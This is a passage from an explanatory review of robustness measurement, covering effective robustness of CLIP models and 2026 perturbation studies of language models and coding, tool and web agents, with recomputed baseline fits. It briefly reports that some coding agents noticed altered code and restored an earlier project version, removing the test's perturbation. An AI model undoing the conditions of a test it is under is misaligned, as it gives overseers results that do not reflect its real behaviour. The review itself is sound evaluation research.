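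They demonstrated this by changing the clean test. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. With ImageNet accuracy as the clean score, the YFCC models were mostly above the ImageNet models' trend. With accuracy on held-out YFCC photographs as the clean score, the ImageNet models were mostly above the YFCC models' trend. The models and their shifted scores were the same in both comparisons, so changing the clean test was enough to reverse which group appeared more robust.

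Shi and colleagues therefore predict the shifted score from both clean scores. If x is accuracy on ImageNet and y is accuracy on a test drawn from the other training collection, their baseline is

logit(P) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b.

They fit w₁, w₂ and b by ordinary least squares. The reference models include some trained on each collection alone and some on mixtures of the two, so that x and y vary separately. The baseline is then a plane instead of a line, and effective robustness is a model's height above the plane.

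Suppose both weights are 0.5 and b is −0.5. Model I, trained on ImageNet, scores 80% on ImageNet and 60% on web photographs. Model W, trained on web photographs, scores 60% on ImageNet and 80% on web photographs. Both score 60% under shift, as the plane predicts. But a typical ImageNet model with 60% on ImageNet might score only 40% on web photographs, and therefore 38% under shift. W would then be 22 points above the ImageNet models' trend if accuracy were measured only on ImageNet, and I would be 22 points above the web-trained models' trend if it were measured only on web photographs.

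The next table shows how much the advantage shrank in practice. LAION is a public collection of web images with captions. The fit did not include the downloaded models.

| CLIP models | Shifted test | Effective robustness, ImageNet as the only clean test | Effective robustness, two clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on YFCC | average of four | +2.59 | +0.77 |
| Trained on LAION | average of four | +5.96 | 0.00 |
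| Downloaded, trained on LAION | average of four | +22.59 | +1.30 |
| Downloaded, trained on LAION | ImageNetV2 | +4.70 | +0.38 |
| Downloaded, trained on LAION | ImageNet-R | +39.80 | +7.49 |
| Downloaded, trained on LAION | ImageNet Sketch | +38.92 | −1.31 |
| Downloaded, trained on LAION | ObjectNet | +6.94 | −1.35 |

Adding a variable to a baseline never worsens its fit to its own reference models, so a better fit alone would prove little. But some of the improvements were very large, such as the rise in R² from 0.22 to 0.98 for ImageNet-R in the comparison of ImageNet and LAION models. The plane also predicted the downloaded models well, which overfitting can't explain.

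The two baselines suit different questions. Suppose a team wants to know whether training on LAION instead of ImageNet would help on drawings, for models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The gain of almost 40 points on ImageNet-R is real and worth having. The plane also holds accuracy on LAION images fixed, which removes part of the effect the team wants to measure, because that accuracy partly reflects what the model learned from LAION. The plane is the better baseline for testing whether CLIP's training method makes a model robust beyond its skill on familiar images, and the answer is mostly no.

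The second clean test may also be too similar to the shifted ones. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) estimates that 8% to 14% of images in random samples from a reduced version of LAION are renditions, such as drawings and paintings. A test drawn from LAION probably contains some too. If so, accuracy on it would predict accuracy on ImageNet-R partly because both tests measure how well a model recognizes renditions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the shifted tests may now be familiar to models trained on web data.

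Some of the advantage also remains under the stricter baseline. The downloaded models keep 7.5 points on ImageNet-R, and fine-tuned LAION models with averaged weights keep 4.7 points on average and 10.2 on sketches. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about weight averaging because it is unclear which training data to count for an averaged model.

Their result is compatible with the main finding of Fang and colleagues. Both studies trace CLIP's unusual scores to its training images. They differ on whether to call the benefit robustness or a wider range of familiar images.

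### Copies, drawings and the choice of data

CLIP's scores would mean little on either baseline if its training data had included the shifted test images. Radford and colleagues searched for such overlap in 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. Removing the overlapping images rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points, though they couldn't check how many copies their detector missed among the 400 million training images.

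Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for images that were merely similar. They found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contained near-duplicates of only 0.04%. For ImageNet's own test photographs, the figures were 0.14% for LAION-400M and 2.67% for ImageNet's training set, so on the clean test overlap favours models trained on ImageNet.

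They then removed every LAION image that was closer to a shifted test image than any ImageNet training image was, and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so near copies explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* removed a much broader set of images. It trained CLIP only on LAION's natural photographs, with no renditions, and compared it with CLIP trained on equally many images of both kinds. Without renditions, CLIP did substantially worse on unfamiliar kinds of images at every training set size tested. The two results are consistent if removing the closest matches leaves many other drawings to learn from. CLIP doesn't need to have seen a particular sketch to recognize it, but much of its success on sketches seems to depend on having seen some.

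More recent comparisons suggest that the selection of training images matters as well as their number. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested four CLIP models with the same architecture but different training collections. Careful selection improved robustness to altered images, while larger collections without quality control helped little. On ImageNet-R, however, the four models' failure rates were all between 6.3% and 9.5%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that CLIP models trained on curated data rely less on the background of an image, and that a larger model isn't necessarily more robust. Neither result measures effective robustness, but the second qualifies the idea that zero-shot models avoid shortcuts. These models can still learn shortcuts from their own training data, though not those peculiar to ImageNet.

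### A test for any robustness method

To test a method meant to improve robustness, researchers should compare the treated model with ordinary models that have the same clean score. If the method changes the training data, they should repeat the comparison using a second clean test drawn from the new data. An advantage that appears only with the original clean test means the new data made more kinds of input familiar to the model. This may be what a user needs, but an ordinary model with the same scores on both clean tests would do as well.

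*CLIMP* (2026) is a version of CLIP built on a Mamba network instead of the usual transformer. Its best variant averages 35.2% on five shifted versions of ImageNet, 2 points above the best transformer trained for comparison. On one of the five, two variants also beat a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data, which the researchers take as direct evidence that architecture can outweigh the amount of data. The 2-point lead could come entirely from higher clean accuracy, so the first comparison needs transformers with the same ImageNet accuracy. The second comparison also needs a clean test for each training set, because the two models learned from different images.

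Outsiders often can't run the full test. As Shi and colleagues point out, their baseline requires knowing what every model was trained on, and many developers keep this private. Without that knowledge, a researcher can still show that one model does better on shifted inputs than others with the same score on a particular clean test, but can't tell how much of the difference comes from familiarity with those inputs.

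## Perturbation experiments on language models and agents

The experiments on CLIP compared models at equal clean accuracy. Most studies of language models and agents instead measure how far each model drops below its own clean score, and test whether more capable models drop less. The main studies of 2026 reach different conclusions, partly because they use different measures of the drop and different definitions of capability.

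### Altered prompts

Single-turn tests are the simplest case, because the model answers once and uses no tools. *Brittlebench* tests eight language models on multiple-choice questions from six standard tests, including MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. It alters the prompts in four ways that don't change the right answer: adding typos and spacing errors, putting stray characters around the prompt, adding context such as a persona, or substituting paraphrases written by GPT-4o. For each kind of change, it measures the drop in accuracy from the clean prompt to the worst version and averages that drop over the six tests.

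Taking the worst version exaggerates small drops. If three rewordings do no harm and each score has a standard error of 1 point, the worst of the three will still show a drop of about 0.85 points on average.

Claude Opus 4.5 loses an average of 2.6 points over the four kinds of change, GPT-5 in its minimal-thinking mode loses 5.1, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B loses 11.5. In the researchers' averages, GPT-5 has the largest decline only for paraphrases, where it loses 5.7 points and no other model loses more than 1.2. Three of the six open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) lose more than GPT-5 over all four kinds, although the researchers write that GPT-5 has the largest absolute declines despite its high baseline.

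The researchers conclude that scale hasn't removed this sensitivity, and that robustness is a distinct property that can't be inferred from average accuracy. Their main evidence is a "brittleness score", which they calculate from whether the model is right on each question under each version of the prompt. The score is the share of the variance in these results that comes from the model getting the same question right in some versions and wrong in others. The rest of the variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions. The score is about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

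This score depends heavily on accuracy. Suppose a strong model is always right on 90 of 100 questions and is right on half of the versions of the other 10. Its brittleness score is 53%. A weak model that is always right on 40 questions, always wrong on 50 and right half the time on the remaining 10 has a score of only 10%. Both models give inconsistent answers on the same number of questions, but the strong one has much less variance from other sources. The score is useful for explaining why results on a test vary, but it doesn't separate robustness from accuracy.

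*Brittlebench* also reports that a single perturbation changes the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, but this figure counts even one swap between neighbours as a change. When the researchers split words or added spaces around punctuation, the rank correlation between clean and perturbed scores was 0.87 to 0.91, about what one or two such swaps among six models would produce. Correlations were lower, at 0.63 to 0.67, when they put quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt.

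The same study measured the robustness of Claude Opus 4.5 with and without chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Chain-of-thought raised accuracy, correcting about 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, but the average accuracy drop under three word-level perturbations shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Accuracy therefore rose 0.41 points more on perturbed prompts than on clean ones, so nearly all of the improvement was common to both.

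Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, study both the model's internal processing and its output. They corrupt Wikipedia passages in six ways and feed them to four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. The models are old or small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the systems behind today's agents, but they show how much the conclusions depend on the choice of measure.

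When Chan and colleagues corrupted 30% of the text, replacing characters changed GPT-2's generated continuations more than replacing whole tokens did (0.88 against 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1). But replacing tokens raised the model's prediction loss more, from 3.9 to 8.6, while replacing characters raised it to 7.2. The researchers conclude that claims based on a single measure can mislead, and that the pattern of damage is only partly consistent across the six models.

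They compare the two families by subtracting the rise in loss in one from the rise in the other. This removes the difference in clean loss, just as using the absolute drop removes the difference in clean accuracy. Because the loss is a logarithm, the comparison treats two models as equally robust if the probability they assign to the text falls by the same factor. The families also split text into tokens differently, so equal rises in loss per token don't mean quite the same thing.

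### The case for a separate axis

Rabanser and colleagues make the fullest case for measuring reliability, including robustness, separately from accuracy. They tested agents on two benchmarks, using 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The first benchmark was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, which requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers, for example by changing a flight booking. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks and left out the others because earlier work had found errors in them.

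Each agent attempted every task five times under clean conditions. The researchers then reworded each task in five ways, injected faults, such as failed tool calls, with a probability of 0.2, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. They measured robustness as the retention ratio, capped at 1.

Most models scored near the ceiling for faults and for changed tools, while their scores for reworded instructions differed widely. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive because it means that agents cope with real technical failures but have trouble with rephrased instructions. The difference may instead come from how severe the perturbations were. If each call fails independently one time in five, three attempts in a row will all fail less than 1% of the time, so retrying is enough for a near-perfect score. The researchers say that their changes to the environment cover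 only some of those that agents meet in practice.

Their argument for a separate axis is easiest to see for consistency, which they measure by repeating the same task. Suppose two agents both succeed on 60% of attempts. The steady agent always solves the same 60 tasks in 100 and always fails the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving any task. A company can find out which requests the steady agent can't handle and send them to a person, but it can't do this with the erratic agent. Rabanser and colleagues define the consistency of an agent on one task as

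(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average it over tasks. The steady agent scores 1 and the erratic one 0.04, although their accuracy is the same.

Rabanser and colleagues use cases like this in their reply to the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway. They compare it to the observation that a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, which is true but doesn't help with classifiers that make errors. They expect agents to keep making errors on benchmarks, because researchers design harder ones as models improve. They also argue that separate measures are useful to developers even if reliability and accuracy often improve together, because a single accuracy score doesn't show which weakness to work on.

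Their results provide some support. Over the 24 months, accuracy rose much more than the overall reliability score, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways and use a different one each time. Since consistency often falls as models grow, it seems unlikely to be just a measure of capability.

This is much weaker evidence about robustness. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and a measure of how well an agent predicts its own success, so it can stay flat while robustness improves. Rabanser and colleagues report that robustness generally does improve with model size. Their data therefore suggest that consistency is separate from accuracy, but robustness gains could still be mostly accuracy gains.

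On GAIA, they found no systematic relation between robustness and task difficulty. This matters for comparing strong agents with weak ones, because strong agents solve harder tasks and could look more fragile if perturbations did more harm to those tasks. That doesn't seem to have been a large problem here.

### Noise from users and tools

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used much harsher perturbations in *AgentNoiseBench*. They studied logs of real interactions between users and agents and sorted the problems they found into two groups. User noise includes vague or contradictory instructions, irrelevant details and changes of subject. Tool noise includes failed calls, incomplete answers, false information and misleading content.

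A language model then inserted these problems into existing tasks. The researchers repeatedly revised its instructions so that the noise would reduce the performance of a strong reference agent (they suggest OpenAI's o3) as much as possible while leaving each task solvable. They then used the final instructions for every agent. Tuning the noise against one agent could put that agent at a disadvantage, though o3 kept a larger share of its successes than most models on the two interactive benchmarks.

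These benchmarks were τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and VitaBench, which has tasks based on everyday applications such as deliveries. A third group of tasks required agents to search for several facts and combine them. These tasks had only tool noise because they involved no user. Each agent attempted every task four times. Wang and colleagues report an average relative drop of 20.8%, with drops of 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-bench and 16.8% on the search tasks.

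For a finer comparison, the table shows Wang and colleagues' published scores averaged over all 25 model configurations, and the relative drops calculated from these averages. The averages by benchmark differ slightly from the ones they report. "Thinking" models reason at length before they act.

| Benchmark and noise | Clean score | Noisy score | Relative drop, all models | Relative drop, non-thinking | Relative drop, thinking |
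|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tool noise | 64% | 42% | 34% | 38% | 31% |
| τ²-bench, user noise | 64% | 56% | 11% | 13% | 10% |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 41% | 32% | 23% | 26% | 20% |
| VitaBench, user noise | 41% | 33% | 19% | 21% | 17% |
| Search, tool noise | 36% | 29% | 20% | 18% | 22% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are far more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They explain that a model can often guess what a confused user meant but not what a database contains. The gap is large on τ²-bench but small on VitaBench. Rabanser and colleagues found the reverse, with agents that handled faulty tools well and varied most when the wording changed. The two studies tested different faults at different levels of severity, so neither result is likely to hold for agents in general.

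Failed calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise, and contradictory instructions were the most harmful kind of user noise. Vague instructions did little harm. In tests on four model families, noise in the middle of a task did more harm than noise near the beginning or end.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related. They compared thinking and non-thinking models in each scenario, and report that the thinking models were less robust in most of them. After reading the agents' reasoning, they suggest that thinking models mistake noise for a meaningful clue and build an elaborate but false explanation around it. They attribute this to training data from which developers have removed most noise.

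The averages in the table don't fit this conclusion well. The thinking models lose a smaller share of their successes in four of the five rows, and a larger share only on the search tasks. They also have higher clean scores on all three benchmarks, so their smaller losses may reflect higher accuracy rather than reasoning itself. The groups also contain different models, so the effect of thinking is hard to isolate. The study therefore doesn't establish that reasoning ability and robustness are unrelated, and it doesn't test whether clean scores predict noisy ones.

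### Rewritten code

Mahmud and colleagues tested agents that repair software. They ran Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each in two scaffolds. The simpler one, mini-SWE agent, gives the model only a command line. OpenCode adds tools for reading, editing and searching, and can pass parts of the work to subagents. The tasks were 28 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from the harder SWE-bench Pro, which makes 16 configurations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

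The researchers wrote 14 rules for rewriting code without changing its behaviour. Some resemble ordinary editing, such as swapping the two branches of an if-statement. Others plant decoys, such as a method that never runs but whose name appears in the problem description, so an agent searching for that name will find the decoy. Each altered version of a project used three of the rules, which were always applied to the files the agent needed to repair, among others. A typical version changed about 7% of the project's lines.

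The average success rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, but the drop was statistically significant in only 6, and the largest was 6.7 points. With 95% intervals, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 16, so the effect is real but small. It is also uneven across tasks. In the configuration with the largest drop (Claude Opus 4.5 with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro), three tasks account for about two-thirds of the loss.

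The models' robustness ranking changed with the scaffold and the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, the least of the four models, and 5.5 points with OpenCode, the most. Mahmud and colleagues call this a jagged frontier, and because of it they don't treat robustness as a property of the model alone. Some of the variation must be noise, because most of the drops are too small to distinguish from zero, and ranking four such drops will give a different order almost every time. The largest reversals, such as Qwen's, are harder to explain as noise.

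By contrast, the models' ranking by success rate hardly changed. It was the same before and after the rewriting in three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark, and in the fourth, two models that had been 0.2 points apart swapped places. The model with the best clean score would therefore almost always have been the best on the rewritten code as well.

On average across the four models, mini-SWE agent lost fewer points than OpenCode on both benchmarks (1.3 against 1.9 on Verified, and 1.9 against 3.7 on Pro). On Pro, mini-SWE agent had the lower clean score, 76.4% against 79.3%, so higher accuracy can't explain its smaller loss. But OpenCode solved slightly more of the rewritten Pro tasks, 75.7% against 74.5%.

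Mahmud and colleagues also remark that a more capable model such as Claude Opus 4.5 can lose more points than weaker ones. Their design makes this likely even if Opus is no more fragile, because a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose. They also chose tasks that Opus had already solved, which raised its clean score in particular.

Successful repairs on SWE-bench Verified also cost 4% to 23% more after the rewriting in all eight configurations, a harm that success rates don't capture. Some agents noticed the strange code and restored an earlier version of the project, which removed the perturbation. The researchers limited the number of decoys to make this less common, so the reported drops in success rate describe agents facing changes subtle enough to pass as ordinary code.

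### One run per variant

Mahmud and colleagues ran each agent once on each of a task's 20 rewritten versions. They show that using fewer versions and running the agent several times on each would make the estimate of the average drop less precise, even though a single run gives a poor estimate of how hard a particular version is.

Let p be the agent's chance of success on a randomly chosen version. A perturbed result then varies for two reasons. Some versions are harder than others, so p itself has a variance, σ². The agent can also succeed or fail by luck on a given version, which adds an average variance of ν. With R runs in total and K runs on each version, there are R/K versions, and the average success rate has a variance of

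(Kσ² + ν) / R.

The number of runs per version, K, multiplies only σ². Repeating a version averages out only the randomness in the agent's behavior, while running the agent on a new version also averages out differences in difficulty between versions, so the variance is smallest when K is 1. The average is unbiased for any K because even a single run succeeds with the right probability.

For example, suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on half the versions and a 50% chance on the rest. Then σ² is 0.04 and ν is 0.17. The table shows three ways to use 20 runs.

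| Versions | Runs on each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 points |
| 5 | 4 | 13 points |
| 1 | 20 | 22 points |

Using a single version more than doubles the error, because that version may be an easy or a hard one. The argument depends on new versions taking much less compute to make than the agent takes to run, which is true here because a program does the rewriting.

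Running each version once can't show which versions are hard, because a single failure may come from a difficult version or from bad luck. A researcher who wants to know the worst case, or which kind of rewriting causes failures, has to run some versions more than once.

Even with 20 runs under each condition, the results for single tasks are too noisy to interpret, because a change must be at least about 25 points to be distinguishable from zero. Only 14 of the 432 combinations of task and configuration showed such a change, fewer than the 22 or so that exact 95% intervals would produce by chance.

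The same reasoning applies to the choice of tasks. The 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified took 560 clean runs per configuration. Running each of the benchmark's 500 tasks once would have taken fewer runs and given a better estimate for the benchmark as a whole, but almost no information about individual tasks. Mahmud and colleagues make clear that their significance tests apply only to the chosen tasks.

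### Twelve ways to alter what an agent is told

Xu and colleagues made the most direct test of whether capable models are more robust. They altered one of four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures it should follow, information carried over from earlier in the task, or the descriptions of its tools. In each, they removed something, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, which makes 12 kinds of perturbation.

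Ten models attempted 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, which has long tasks that involve many software tools. Each model attempted every task once in its original form and once under each kind of perturbation. Performance fell for every model on both benchmarks, with an average relative drop of 21.8% on APEX-Agents and 26.4% on Toolathlon.

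The most harmful perturbation depended on the benchmark. On Toolathlon, it was by far the removal of information from the user's request, which an agent could recover only by asking the user. On APEX-Agents, several kinds of perturbation did similar damage, especially those involving procedures or irrelevant information.

Xu and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on many other tests. More capable models tended to lose a smaller share of their scores on both benchmarks, and the three with the highest index values lost less than half as much as the others on average. But the relation was weak and not statistically significant. The models' robustness ranking on one benchmark was also almost unrelated to their ranking on the other. Xu and colleagues conclude that people should measure robustness in the setting where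 they plan to use an agent rather than infer it from general capability.

This is sensible advice, but the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter. With ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate relation. The index values are also approximate, because they refer to the best published result for each model family, not always to the version the researchers ran.

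Using an outside index does avoid an error caused by luck in the clean runs. Suppose an agent would succeed on 30% of clean tasks and 24% of perturbed ones in the long run, a relative drop of 20%. Its perturbed score is averaged over 300 attempts, so it should be close to 24%, but its clean score comes from only 25. If the agent is lucky and solves 10 of the 25, its clean score is 40% and its relative drop also appears to be 40%. If it solves only 6, its clean score is 24% and it appears to lose nothing. Luck in the clean runs therefore makes agents with high clean scores look fragile. It can't affect the index this way, because the index comes from other tests.

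Xu and colleagues also give an example relevant to the equal-score reading. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both score 64.0 on the original APEX-Agents tasks, but under perturbation Qwen loses 43% of its score and Hunyuan only 15.5%. One pair can't show how common such gaps are, and with 25 clean attempts each, the models may be less evenly matched than their scores suggest.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 attempts in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never mentioned that anything might be wrong, and it didn't suggest in any of the 30 that someone had altered its instructions or tools. Its most common mistake was to accept a false value and carry it through to the final answer. Because the researchers read only failures, we don't know whether the agent flagged problems more often when it succeeded.

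Obvious changes may do less harm than subtle ones. When Hunyuan-3-High worked with a false description of a tool, its success rate fell by 21 points. It fell by only 4 or 5 points when a tool was missing or the tool list included one that didn't exist. These figures come from about 20 tasks each, so they are only suggestive. But a missing tool soon produces an error, while a false description gives the agent no sign that anything is wrong.

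Hunyuan's successful attempts also used 73% more tokens on average. A few extremely long attempts caused the increase, and the median hardly changed. An agent can therefore keep much of its success rate and still cost far more to run. Each test contained only one perturbation. In *Brittlebench*, some pairs of perturbations lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than either did alone.

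### Different measures, different meanings of capability

| Study | Measure of the loss | What stands for capability | Conclusion about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Brittlebench* | points lost on the worst version | model size, average accuracy | frontier models are still sensitive |
| Rabanser and colleagues | capped retention ratio | accuracy, model size, release date | reliability is separate, though robustness generally improves with size |
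| Wang and colleagues | relative drop | extended reasoning | not closely related to robustness |
| Mahmud and colleagues | points lost | success rate on the original code | more capable models can lose more |
| Xu and colleagues | relative drop | an index from other tests | weak, non-significant link with smaller losses |

These conclusions could all be true of the same agents, even though they sound contradictory. A strong model may lose more points than a weak one but a smaller share of its score. A reasoning mode may not improve robustness even if larger models are more robust.

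The perturbations also differ in severity. Average losses were only about 1.5% to 5% of the clean score in the study by Mahmud and colleagues, depending on the scaffold and benchmark, compared with more than 20% in the studies by Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. Losses of 1.5% to 5% leave little room for strong and weak agents to differ, so chance plays a larger part in their ranking.

None of the studies fitted a trend to its agents' clean and perturbed scores, so they are mainly relevant to the retention reading of the question, which is whether better agents keep more of their successes. They provide only a few isolated comparisons for the equal-score reading, such as the one between two models with equal scores on APEX-Agents.

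### Training agents on noisy tasks

If agents fail under noise because their training data contain too little of it, training them on noisy tasks should help. Wang and colleagues propose this as the next step, using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score for each attempt. But this practice can also make an agent better at the tasks themselves, which raises its score both with and without noise.

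Ordinary progress can raise the score on noisy tasks by more than the score on clean ones, as in the step from agent Y's scores to agent X's in the earlier example. A larger gain on noisy tasks therefore isn't enough to show that robustness has improved.

A better experiment trains a second copy of the agent for equally long on clean tasks. Suppose the results are as follows.

| Agent | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
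|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 50% | 35% |
| After training on clean tasks | 60% | 44% |
| After training on noisy tasks | 58% | 50% |

Training on noisy tasks adds 15 points under noise and 8 without it. Training on clean tasks also adds 9 points under noise, so the noise in the training tasks accounts for 6 of the 15 points, rather than the 7 found by subtracting the gain without noise. It also lowers the score on clean tasks by 2 points compared with clean training. An airline would therefore do better with the agent trained on noisy tasks only if its tools fail on more than a quarter of requests.

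The test should also include kinds of noise that were absent from training. The image classifier trained on altered colour saturation became very good at handling it but hardly better at handling other changes. Likewise, an agent trained with failed tool calls may learn to retry them, which won't help when a tool returns a false answer without an error message.

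## Effective robustness computed from published agent scores

Agent studies publish the clean and perturbed scores needed to fit a baseline trend, but as of October 2026 no paper seems to have fitted one to a set of agents. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested 13 web-browsing agents on 140 tasks, each in two versions. In each task the agent opens a dashboard, reads a chart and submits a decision, such as which region should get priority. The two versions differ only in whether the chart is misleading.

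Average success fell from 77% with clean charts to 43% with misleading ones. The correlation between an agent's clean accuracy and the share of its clean successes that it repeated with misleading charts was −0.07. Clean and misleading-chart scores were also only weakly correlated, at 0.16 across the 13 pairs. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both solved 117 clean tasks, but with misleading charts GPT-5.5 solved 51 and GPT-5.6-Sol solved 72. Without a clear trend, there is no baseline for computing effective robustness, but these two agents suggest that agents with the same clean score can differ by 15 points under perturbation.

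The kind of perturbation may explain the missing trend. Every task includes a wrong option that matches what the misleading chart appears to show. Agents failed 689 times on tasks they had solved with an honest chart, and in 616 of those cases they chose that option. Miller and colleagues' theory of the linear trend doesn't cover shifts that make a particular mistake more likely.

Li and colleagues also report how many tasks each agent solved in both versions, which is enough to calculate flip rates. With misleading charts, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 44% of the tasks it had solved with honest charts, and GPT-5.6-Sol failed 41%. Haiku looks much more robust when measured by its total score, which fell only 16 points, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6-Sol. Its drop was smaller because it had fewer successes to lose and because it solved 15 tasks with misleading charts that it had failed with honest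 ones, compared with 3 for GPT-5.6-Sol.

They tried two remedies. A general warning about charts raised the average score of six agents on misleading charts from 40.8% to 45.6%. They gave the warning only with misleading charts, so we don't know whether it would also have raised scores on clean ones. They tested the other remedy, a written procedure for checking charts, on both the misleading and clean versions. With it, an agent running on GPT-5.4 solved 60 tasks instead of 57 with misleading charts, and 116 instead of 112 with clean ones. This looks like a small accuracy gain with no robustness gain, and the change on misleading charts could easily be due to chance.

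Other studies have too few agents or too narrow a range of clean scores for a trend:

- *ToolRobustBench* (2026) concludes that clean performance doesn't predict performance under perturbation. Its seven models score between 92.7% and 100% on clean tasks and between 66% and 77% under perturbation. With clean scores this close to the ceiling, the data can't test whether weaker models do worse.
- *SWE-Residual* (2026) asks coding agents to take over work that a previous agent wrongly submitted as complete. Its five agents lose between 20.6 and 53.5 points, and their ranking can reverse.
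- *StressWeb* (2026) reports that some web agents with strong clean scores degrade more than others, so clean rankings don't always carry over.

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) uses a different baseline for language models, the robustness that random success at the same rate would produce. It finds that models do far better than this baseline on every benchmark. This rules out chance as the source of their stability, but it doesn't show that a model is more robust than others of equal accuracy.

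### A close fit on Toolathlon

Xu et al. and Wang et al. published scores that cover wider ranges. The fits and residuals below are calculated from published scores and don't appear in the papers. Each fit is an ordinary least-squares line in plain percentages, and an agent's effective robustness is its distance above the line.

Xu and colleagues tested ten models on Toolathlon. The line through their scores is

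P = 1.04 × C − 7.6,

with a correlation of 0.97.

| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Relative drop | Score on the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 34.0 | 29.7 | 13% | 27.8 | +1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.0 | 28.3 | 12% | 25.7 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.0 | 24.1 | 25% | 25.7 | −1.6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28% | 25.7 | −2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.0 | 21.4 | 24% | 21.5 | −0.1 |
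| Kimi-K2.6 | 24.0 | 16.4 | 32% | 17.4 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22% | 17.4 | +1.3 |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48% | 9.0 | −0.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16.0 | 7.1 | 56% | 9.0 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 12.0 | 7.1 | 41% | 4.9 | +2.2 |

No model is more than 3 points from the line, although the relative drops range from 12% to 56%. Qwen3.8-Max loses 41% of its score and Claude Opus 5 only 12%, but their effective robustness is about the same. Qwen is one of the most fragile agents by relative drop, but it does slightly better than expected for an agent with its clean score.

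Three models have a clean score of exactly 32, so we can compare them without fitting a line. Their perturbed scores range from 23.0 to 28.3. Each comes from about 300 attempts, so chance could produce a gap of roughly 5 points between two of them. This comparison therefore gives almost no evidence of robustness beyond accuracy on Toolathlon.

Measured by retention, the stronger agents are clearly better. A slope near 1 with a negative intercept means that all agents lose about the same number of points, here between 6 and 7, which is a larger share of a low score. Opus solved 8 of the 25 clean tasks. Each task has 12 perturbed versions, so Opus would have had 96 successes if the perturbations had no effect, and it had about 11 fewer. Qwen would have had 36, and it had about 15 fewer.

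Equal flip rates can't produce this pattern. In the flip model, the intercept is the share of failures that become successes, which can't be negative. The 95% interval for the Toolathlon intercept runs from about −13 to −2.5, so the perturbations must break a larger share of the weaker agents' successes. This is possibly because weaker agents only just manage the tasks they solve, so a small complication can make them fail.

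GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0% in the table is puzzling, because Toolathlon marks each task as passed or failed and no number of passes out of 25 gives that percentage. Leaving this model out changes the line only slightly, to a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of −6.9.

### The outlier on APEX-Agents

The same ten models are much more scattered on APEX-Agents. The correlation is 0.71, the slope is 0.80, and models are typically 13 points from the fitted line. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has the highest clean score, 88.0, but scores only 47.0 under perturbation, 22 points below the line. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.86 and the line becomes P = 1.05 × C − 16.1.

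Effective robustness doesn't seem to carry over between the two benchmarks. Qwen3.8-Max is 2 points above the line on Toolathlon and 14 points below it on APEX-Agents. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is −0.23, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten models.

The DeepSeek-V4-Flash score conflicts with another part of the same paper. Xu and colleagues say they examined every case where this model solved the original task but failed the perturbed version, and they count only 10 on APEX-Agents. If each attempt was scored as pass or fail, a 41-point drop over 300 attempts would require at least 123 such cases.

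The clean scores show little sign of partial credit, which could in principle explain the difference. APEX-Agents can award part of the marks for a partly correct answer, so an attempt could lose many marks without counting as a failure. But eight of the ten clean scores are multiples of 4%, as they would be if each of the 25 tasks were marked only pass or fail. Hunyuan-3-High solved 16 of the 25 clean tasks according to the paper's appendix, which matches its published score of 64.0 exactly.

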